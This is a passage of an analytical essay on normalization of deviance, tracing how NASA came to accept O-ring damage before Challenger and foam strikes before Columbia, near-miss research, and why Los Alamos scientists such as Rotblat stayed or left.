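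In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure inside a firing motor. The joint should have tightened, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. He called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. He also wrote two memos, which the head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. In the first, Ray warned of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

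In 1980 NASA listed the joint as a part with a backup, but stated in the same document that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after the pressure had passed about 40% of its maximum. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not count on the second ring, and in December they reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so the program needed a waiver. Headquarters granted it in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Michael Weeks, who signed it, recalled that people had considered the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

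Managers at Marshall and the head of the shuttle program went on believing that the second ring would work except in rare cases where the parts fitted badly. Some paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall still described the joint as having a backup long after the official change.

### How damage became acceptable

Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, and engineers took them apart and inspected the rings. The table lists the most important discoveries, with flights numbered in order of launch. Some of the damage was in the joints between cases, where Challenger's leak later occurred, and some was in a similar joint that held the nozzle.

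| Flight | Damage | Response | Next launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | No readiness review for the next flight considered it | Flight 3, March 1982 |
| 10, February 1984 | Erosion of first rings in both boosters | Headquarters accepted that some erosion might happen again | Flight 11, April 1984 |
| 15, January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in four joints, and the first heat damage to a second ring | Headquarters accepted the risk, citing brief exposure to gas and the second ring | Flight 16, April 1985 |
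| 17, April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the second lost 0.032 | Marshall changed a leak test, imposed a formal constraint on launches, and waived it | Flight 19, July 1985 |
| 22, October 1985 | Soot past the first ring in two joints between cases | The headquarters review for the next flight did not mention it | Flight 23, November 1985 |

Flight 18 is missing from the last column because it flew before anyone had inspected the nozzle joint from flight 17.

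The acceptance of erosion in 1984 was based on a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a first ring, and the test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The margin was only about 5%, although a ring in another test sealed with 0.125 inches missing. A ring on flight 17 then lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that this ring had not sealed and that the calculation applied only to rings that did.

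The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, had little trust in the calculation even for rings that did seal. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he explained that it relied on a curve fitted to test results, some of which were twice as high as the curve and some half as high. With errors that large, a predicted loss of 0.090 inches could turn out to be 0.18, more than any ring had survived in the laboratory tests. Officials also spoke of a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The crack means the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

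One of NASA's safety checks probably made the damage more common. To make sure the rings were in place, crews pumped air into the space between them, and the air could blow holes in the putty. At ignition, these holes directed jets of hot gas at the first ring. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at both organizations knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because, at lower pressure, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

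### Vaughan's five steps

Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, an enlarged edition of a book first published in 1996, explains how people who kept finding damage could keep approving flights. Vaughan identified a cycle of five steps, which the response to flight 10 illustrates:

1. A signal of danger appears. Inspectors find charred rings in both boosters.
2. Someone officially acknowledges it. Thiokol files a problem report, and Marshall starts tracking the problem.
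3. Engineers review the evidence. They compare the predicted maximum erosion with the laboratory test.
4. Officials accept the risk. On March 30, 1984, headquarters approves the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
5. The shuttle flies. Flight 11 takes off a week later and returns safely.

Vaughan observed that each review used the result of the previous one as its standard. In 1977, any contact between hot gas and a ring would have meant that the design was not working. By 1984 reviewers accepted some erosion of the first ring, and by early 1985 they also accepted gas leaking past it. Each standard was only slightly looser than the last, and because nobody considered the changes together, people in the organization did not notice that their view of what was safe had changed.

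The summary chart from the review after flight 15, for example, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, listed soot between the rings and heat damage to a second ring as effects engineers had never observed before. Its conclusion was that the flight was "consistent with erosion data base". Later, a member of the commission asked Mulloy whether the limit for flight had risen along with the damage. Mulloy agreed that it had, at least where the first ring had failed to seal.

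People who compared the joint with seals elsewhere, rather than with the last shuttle flight, were less comfortable with it. In 1979 staff at a company that made O-rings told Ray that NASA was asking the ring to do more than its design allowed. In 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at another shuttle contractor, compared the joint with the similar one on the Titan rocket, which had flown over a thousand joints without a failure. He thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

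Revising a standard after experience can be reasonable. In *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), Vaughan says that no ground test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle, so engineers expected surprises and learned by flying. A harmless surprise should sometimes make people less worried. But they need to understand why it was harmless before they relax a standard, and they need to keep comparing new results with the original design. The Rogers Commission concluded that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed.

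Feynman found a similar loosening of standards for the shuttle's main engines. NASA apparently began with a rule that two sample engines must each run for twice the time it wanted to certify. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest running time at which inspectors had found a crack. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

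Feynman saw no such drift in the shuttle's computer software. A separate team tested each new version the way a suspicious customer would, and programmers investigated every error the team found as if it had occurred in flight. These groups worked for the same agency and faced the same launch schedule as the rest of the shuttle program, so normalization of deviance was not inevitable at NASA.

### Schedules and lost information

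Vaughan thought normalization alone could not explain the accident. Her book names two other causes, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. One is a "culture of production", in which engineers as well as managers saw trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. The other is "structural secrecy", in which an organization's divisions and layers keep people from understanding what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything.

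The pressure to save money began before the first flight. When NASA chose a booster contractor in 1973, its evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four companies on design and development, but selection officials decided that its low cost outweighed the technical criticisms. In October 1985, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the company's O-ring task force with the word "HELP!" He complained that the team had only eight to ten committed engineers and that people in other departments were resisting its requests.

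Two months later Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Rogers Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's head of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Five days before the launch, an entry in the system marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry an error.

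The handling of the warning about cold is the clearest example of structural secrecy. After flight 15, Marshall's shuttle managers received an 18-page briefing which said that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the first ring. Headquarters received a single page that did not mention temperature. Officials there never heard about the launch constraint or the six times Mulloy waived it. Because the booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, it never sent the reports that would have alerted the managers above it. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

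But lost information can't explain everything. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a complete history of the damage. They called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but said it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next launch.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F for the next morning's launch. The coldest O-rings on any previous launch had been at 53°F, on flight 15, which also had the worst soot. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah, and they agreed that the cold was a serious concern. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked that engineers rather than program managers make the launch recommendation.

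That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. According to testimony collected by the Rogers Commission, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rubber, so pushing a ring into the gap would be like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The second ring was reliable only for about the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, before the joint opened too far. If the first ring sealed too slowly, the second might no longer be able to take over.

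Boisjoly had some laboratory evidence. In a test reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint's movement at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F. Aerossurance notes that Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch and was now using data it had previously used to justify launching. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on flight 22, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on flight 15 was blacker and more extensive, but he could not quantify the danger.

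Mulloy argued that the first ring would still seal, and he objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch when the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not recommend a launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realized they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

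When the call resumed, Thiokol's booster manager said that the temperature data were inconclusive, that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. After the call, McDonald kept raising objections with the NASA managers in Florida. Later that night, those managers phoned their superior about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument over the rings.

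Lund later told the commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Before other flights, Thiokol had to show that its motor was ready, but that night its managers looked for proof that the motor would fail and approved the launch when they found none.

### What the earlier flights could show

A chart used in the discussion contributed to the mistake. It plotted temperature against the number of damaged rings, but included only flights that had damage. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to a 1989 analysis by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, which describes how the points formed a U shape, with damage at both low and high temperatures. People therefore concluded that the flight history showed no effect of cold.

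Including the missing flights shows that damage was more common at low temperatures. According to the Rogers Commission, the joints between cases had damage on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. The higher pressure used in the leak test doesn't explain the difference. Of the fifteen flights that used it on these joints, six had damage, including all four cold ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones would be about 1 in 91.

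Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used a standard statistical model in which the odds of damage change steadily with temperature:

log of (p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (temperature)

Here *p* is the probability of damage, and the earlier flights determine *a* and *b*. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the estimated temperature of Challenger's joints, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the pattern 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and requires assumptions about how often damage leads to disaster. But a plot of all the data would have been enough to justify a delay. Aerossurance notes that it is unclear how much of this information anyone had put together by then.

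The 24 safe flights themselves showed very little. If each flight has the same probability *p* of being lost, the chance that 24 in a row return safely is

(1 − p)²⁴

If each flight independently has a probability *p* of being lost, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24, which equals 5% when *p* is about 11.7%. At 95% confidence, 24 safe flights are therefore compatible with a loss rate as high as 11.7%, or more than one flight in nine.

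| Loss rate per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

Suppose a manager starts out thinking that loss rates of 1 in 100 flights and 1 in 100,000 are equally probable. After 24 safe flights, the manager should put the probability of the lower rate at only 56%, because 24 safe flights in a row are likely even at the higher rate. If the next flight is lost, the probability of the lower rate should fall to about 1 in 800.

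Even this calculation makes the record look more reassuring than it was. It counts a flight that returned with burned seals the same as an undamaged one, and it treats launches near freezing and launches on mild days as equally safe.

### Estimates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

When Feynman asked how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight, the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

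The history of rocketry was closer to the engineers' view. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

Engineers disagreed with one another, as well as with managers, about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. Marshall's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. These figures came from interviews, some of them informal, so they are not a survey of opinion at NASA. Still, an outsider who asked insiders for an estimate could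 have received very different answers depending on whom they asked.

Insiders also disagreed about the booster joint, and the sides changed over time. In the late 1970s, engineers at Marshall wanted to redesign the joint, while those at Thiokol defended it. By 1986, engineers at Thiokol were trying to stop a launch that Marshall's managers wanted.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have deliberately exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman observed that it was unclear whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

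### Mistake, mismanagement or gamble

The Rogers Commission blamed poor management as well as the faulty joint. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers approved the launch "to accommodate a major customer". It also wrote that both organizations had accepted growing risks, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission's verdict was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The first would mean that they knowingly risked the crew's lives, and the second that they misjudged the danger.

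Vaughan at first thought the managers had gambled. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers" who ignored the risk. Some evidence supports this view. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that if a joint between cases failed as the nozzle joint on flight 17 had, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". NASA had also recorded in its own list of critical parts that losing the seal could kill the crew. According to Aerossurance, McDonald wrote in his later memoir that some people at NASA and Thiokol were untruthful after the accident. But people may lie to avoid blame for a mistake as well as for a gamble, so this is weak evidence of what they had believed beforehand.

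Vaughan abandoned the theory after reading about 5,000 pages of testimony and the commission's technical appendices. Vaughan told Davies that actions that looked like violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". A waiver, for example, was a formal procedure for approving an exception, but some commissioners thought it meant that managers had simply ignored a requirement. Vaughan also concluded that engineers and managers had decided together, over several years, that the damage was an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, nobody knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Vaughan told Astronomy that the managers were as surprised by the accident as everyone else.

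Boisjoly's testimony partly supports this. He told the commission that the second ring's ability to seal in the first moments after ignition had been a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. His July 1985 memo asked for a team to fix the joint, not for a halt to flights. Ebeling came to think Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told only other members of the task force. So before the cold forecast, even the most worried engineers had mostly gone along with the decision to fly.

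Following the rules does not prove that managers were sincere, however, since a person can fill in every form while knowingly taking a reckless risk. Marshall also seems to have broken the rules at least once. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall did not report this one.

Normalization also describes NASA's official standards better than it describes what every engineer believed. The people who inspected the rings became more alarmed in 1985, despite the earlier safe flights, and Thompson wrote that August that the seal problem had "lately become acute". Reviewers kept approving flights while some of the people supplying the evidence were losing confidence.

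An older explanation, groupthink, fits less well. According to Astronomy, it was dominant until Vaughan's book appeared. The psychologist Irving Janis had proposed that members of close-knit groups suppress disagreement to preserve harmony. The silence at the end of the telephone conference fits this idea, but it followed hours of open argument.

The best evidence of what Marshall's managers believed would be a private estimate of the risk, written before the launch. The closest evidence in the record is Hardy's account of the half hour when Thiokol was off the line. Hardy and several senior advisers in Alabama muted their own line and reviewed the data again, and according to Hardy, none of them disagreed about what it meant. If they expected the joint to fail, they could have said so without Thiokol hearing. But Hardy gave this account only after the accident, when he had an obvious reason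 to want the decision to look sincere.

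## The space shuttle Columbia and experiments on near misses

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. On February 1, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard. Foam had been falling off shuttle fuel tanks since the first shuttle flight in 1981.

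Sally Ride, an astronaut who helped investigate both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident. Vaughan had developed the idea of normalization by studying Challenger's booster seals, so Columbia was a chance to see whether it fit another problem at the same agency. The insiders here are the NASA and contractor staff who ran the shuttle program.

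### From forbidden debris to routine repairs

The tiles that protected the shuttle from heat were so fragile that a light press of a thumbnail could mark them. NASA therefore originally required that no debris come off the critical part of the tank. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris hit the shuttle on every flight and left an average of 143 dents in the tiles. After the first flight, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing that flight if they had known what the tank would shed.

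Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam that workers shaped by hand where the tank was attached to the shuttle. The table shows how NASA handled some of the worst debris.

| Launch | What happened | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece of the ramp measuring 19 by 12 inches came off | Repaired the tiles and closed the problem without correcting its cause |
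| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked off a tile | Switched to an improved booster coating |
| January 1990 | Foam came off the ramp again | Made vent holes in nearby foam, on the theory that trapped gas was pushing it off |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece of the ramp came off, and one tile gouge was the largest on record | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk"; another said foam loss was not a safety issue |
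| April 1993 | Foam came off near the ramp, and a large area of tile was damaged | Called it "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | A piece of the ramp hit a booster | Did not classify it as an anomaly, and kept flying |

Officially, an "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA understood, considered tolerable and did not expect to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. The Board found that managers had confused the two terms. Foam loss did not really meet either definition, since it kept happening and nobody fully understood why.

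After the October 2002 strike, photo analysts recommended classifying it as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers instead asked the tank engineers to find the cause, and let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. At the review for the first of those flights, the tank project argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed.

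NASA's safety office told the same review that there was a 99% chance the area would not shed foam again. It based this figure on 61 flights, leaving out three earlier losses, and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had seen the right one lose foam. One loss among 122 ramps is a rate of 0.8%, which is probably where the 99% came from. The Board had NASA check all the available pictures, which showed that the left ramp had lost foam on 7 of 72 flights, or about 10%.

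NASA was also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Board concluded that this deadline seemed to have influenced the decision to keep flying.

### Three requests for pictures

Analysts noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Over the next few days, NASA and contractor staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken.

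Meanwhile, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Tests had validated it for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers doubted the result because the program had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tiles' tougher inner layer. They still wanted pictures, and Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team, asked whether NASA could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

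On January 22, NASA asked the military to prepare to photograph Columbia, then withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers analyzing the strike. Managers then told those engineers to show a "mandatory" need, which they could hardly do without the pictures. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as engineers had on the night before Challenger's launch.

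According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham also said that nothing could be done even if pictures revealed damage. NASA later studied the question at the Board's request and found that workers could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by February 10 if they had worked around the clock, and that Columbia's crew could have survived in orbit until February 15. A rescue would have been risky, since Atlantis's tank could also have shed foam.

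Emails from the flight suggest that the managers were sincere. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist they trusted, wrote to one of them that a large enough piece of foam could destroy the shuttle, but he expected only a gouge across two or three tiles. Schomburg was not an expert on the panels along the front edge of the wing, where the fatal damage was. Ham wrote that the argument for flying after the October strike "was lousy then and still is", but she was mainly worried about whether it would justify the next launch.

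Most of the engineers did not expect a disaster either. On January 26, after a final analysis, Rocha wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The booster engineers had left a record of growing alarm before the Challenger accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar record about foam. More engineers seem to have accepted the damage this time.

### Why the changes after Challenger were not enough

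NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger and put a former astronaut in charge of the final decision to launch. It also involved working engineers more closely in launch reviews. Officials now met in person and signed for the parts they were responsible for.

These changes mainly concerned decisions before launch. Once Columbia was in orbit, the mission management team met only five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings. After Challenger, NASA had also introduced the label "in-family" for familiar problems so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention, and as a result the familiar ones got less.

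Budget cuts undid other reforms. NASA gave contractors more work while reducing the staff who oversaw them, and the Board found that safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to check. After 87 flights without a major accident, the reforms had become a reason for confidence. According to Spaceflight Now, the Board considered management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

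In *The Columbia Accident*, a presentation to the Board, Vaughan (2003) argued that NASA had replaced people and fixed hardware but left the pressures and habits around them in place. Launch reviews required numbers, so an engineer with only a hunch had little to present. One Board member said that NASA counted every safe flight as data, even one with an anomaly, but did not count a worry about the anomaly. Vaughan agreed, and objected that the term "in-family" sounded friendly. Vaughan said that people who run nuclear submarines would call the same thing a "degradation of specification requirements".

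A Board member asked whether NASA had been in touch since Vaughan's book on Challenger came out in 1996. Vaughan answered that the Forest Service, physicians and people in nuclear regulation had all called, but NASA had not.

### Experiments on near misses

The December 1988 flight of Atlantis was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by luck. The shuttle returned with 707 marks and a missing tile. A thick aluminum plate that covered an antenna happened to be under the missing tile. The commander, Hoot Gibson, later said that without the plate, heat might have burned through.

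In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge a manager whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants tended to treat the narrow escape as a success, although only luck had prevented a failure.

In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group took more risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and propose that near misses make people feel safer. Someone could therefore know the odds and still become bolder, like the risk-tolerant engineers in the dam example, except that experience has made this person more tolerant.

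How people interpret a near miss also affects how careful they are afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes. The security writer Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes them as saying that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" afterwards. But people were more likely to take precautions when a description emphasized how close the event had come to causing harm. A report on the 1988 flight could truthfully say that Atlantis survived the loss of a tile, or that an antenna cover happened to be under the tile it lost. The second description should make readers more careful.

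People seem to find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming, according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace health specialists.

These experiments show that individuals can become less cautious without years of schedule pressure or a manager who dislikes bad news. But judging a written scenario is different from inspecting a shuttle for twenty years, and the experiments don't show how much of NASA's confidence came from this effect.

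### When a near miss should reassure people

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a shuttle is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. If it is sturdy, large pieces of foam hit it on 1% of flights, and 1% of those hits destroy it. If it is fragile, foam hits it on 10% of flights, and 30% of the hits destroy it. Then foam hits the shuttle, and it lands safely. The engineer should now calculate

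P(fragile) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 88%

The near miss should greatly alarm this engineer, because it shows that hits are probably common. But suppose the engineer already knew that foam hits 10% of flights whether the shuttle is sturdy or fragile. The only new information is that the shuttle survived, so the calculation becomes

P(fragile) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) = 41%

When a hazard is already known, a near miss is slightly reassuring. NASA's position had become closer to this, since everyone knew that foam fell off the shuttle. Each safe landing after a foam strike was therefore some evidence that the shuttle could survive strikes.

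But it was weak evidence about large pieces. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had noticed the ramp lose foam on four flights, and all four shuttles landed safely. By the method used earlier for Challenger's 24 flights, four safe landings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 53% each time the ramp lost foam. On most of the 112 flights on the tank project's slide, nobody had seen the ramp lose any foam, so the larger number made the evidence sound much stronger than it was.

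### Would the same drift appear where nothing went wrong?

The main objection to normalization of deviance is that researchers study it in organizations that have had disasters. The shuttle flew with many known problems, most of which never led to a disaster. According to Vaughan, NASA once had 978 items in its most serious category of technical problems. If investigators traced the history of a harmless one, they might find the same gradual acceptance. After the book came out, someone told Vaughan that this would be true of any part of the shuttle.

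If so, finding the pattern before two accidents is weak evidence that it helped cause them. Suppose 80% of harmless problems went through the same steps. Even if those steps had nothing to do with accidents, the chance of finding them before both disasters would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

People can also see misleading patterns in hindsight. Five of the seven known ramp losses happened on Columbia, and the Board nearly faulted NASA for missing this trend before realizing that Columbia had carried a suitable camera earlier than most of the other shuttles. Columbia made 28 of the 113 flights, so if losses were equally likely on every flight, the chance of at least five of the seven happening on Columbia would be about 1 in 100. Counting only flights with pictures of the ramp, the chance is about 1 in 20. The cameras therefore explain much of the trend, though perhaps not all of it.

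One reply is that NASA did not accept every problem. It stopped flying, sometimes for months, to fix wiring faults and cracks in fuel-line supports. The Board explained that those problems were clearly connected to losing a mission, whereas foam and seal damage looked minor. But it is easy to decide after an accident which warnings were clear. Researchers could test Vaughan's prediction that normalization is more likely when a part is complex and the signs of trouble are vague.

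Another reply is that NASA assigned the labels and approved the flights before the accidents. Hindsight may affect which documents investigators emphasize, but not what the documents said. Defenders can also say that the theory is about judgment, so an organization may drift into danger and, by luck, avoid an accident. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to disprove unless someone can measure the danger without waiting for an accident.

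In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing a shuttle to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for 40% of the risk, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. That is about 1 in 2,500 per flight from debris, or about a 4% chance of at least one such loss in 113 flights. Their study covered the tiles and not the panels on the front edge of the wing, so it could not have predicted Columbia's accident. But it suggests that a careful analyst could have considered debris a fairly small risk. NASA's confidence was less reasonable because the agency did not update its hazard analysis after the October 2002 strike or test what a piece of the ramp would do to the wing.

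### What a forward-looking test would need

A fair test would start with every known problem at an organization on a certain date, before anyone knew which would lead to accidents. Reviewers would mark the problems for which the organization had relaxed its standards without learning why the problem was harmless. Researchers would then track how often the marked and unmarked problems led to failures. They would need to compare parts of similar complexity, because complex parts may both confuse reviewers and fail more often.

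Shuttle losses are too rare to compare statistically, so researchers would have to count lesser failures, such as damage beyond a predicted limit. If such failures occurred each year in 3% of the normalized problems and 1% of the others, a one-year study would need about 760 problems in each group, or 1,520 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NASA's whole list has only 978, so researchers would have to follow it for longer or combine data from several organizations.

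They would also need to know what people believed, since an official label can change while the engineers' opinions stay the same. Staff could privately estimate the risk of each problem every year, before and after any near misses. If estimates fell after near misses that revealed a new weakness, that would be good evidence of normalization, even if no accident followed.

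## Nuclear weapons scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore

NASA's records show how its official standards loosened, but not what its engineers thought about the danger when they first arrived. More is known about how scientists came to work on nuclear weapons, first at Los Alamos in New Mexico during the Second World War and later also at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. One of them explained in print why he left, and an anthropologist later recorded more than 100 interviews with others about their lives. The danger of their work depends mostly on how other people might use the weapons, so two scientists can agree about what a bomb does but disagree about whether building it makes war less likely.

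### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. He recalled trying to put the idea out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", according to The Independent. In a 1989 interview with the historian Sherwin (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*), he said it took him months to find a justification for working on a bomb, which was that it could deter Hitler from using one. His former professor in Warsaw refused to advise him but said that he himself would not do such work. Rotblat went ahead after Germany overran Poland, and early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb program, at Los Alamos.

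Rotblat joined because he thought a German bomb would be worse, not because he thought the bomb was safe. Once that threat disappeared, he had no reason to stay, and he left on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat described the decision in a 1985 essay, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shocked him by saying over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Conversations with the physicist Niels Bohr made him worry about an arms race after the war. But according to a 2005 note in The New York Review of Books by a writer who had corresponded with him, he finally left because he learned that Germany had no large bomb project.

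Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, and he asked them why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Some were willing to wait until the war was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

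None of these reasons requires a scientist to think the danger is small. A curious physicist and one worried about a career might both have expected an arms race and kept working anyway. Rotblat's essay is therefore better evidence of how people carry on despite a danger than of how they come to underestimate it.

His departure could hardly have changed the average opinion at Los Alamos, since he seems to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. His colleagues didn't learn the reason, either. Security officers had compiled a file that falsely accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the accusations were invented, but the officers still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Anyone who later counted departures by their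 stated reasons would have missed that he left on moral grounds.

More objectors may never have joined the project. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham names the physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner among those who refused to work on the wartime bomb. Nobody knows how many lesser-known scientists also refused.

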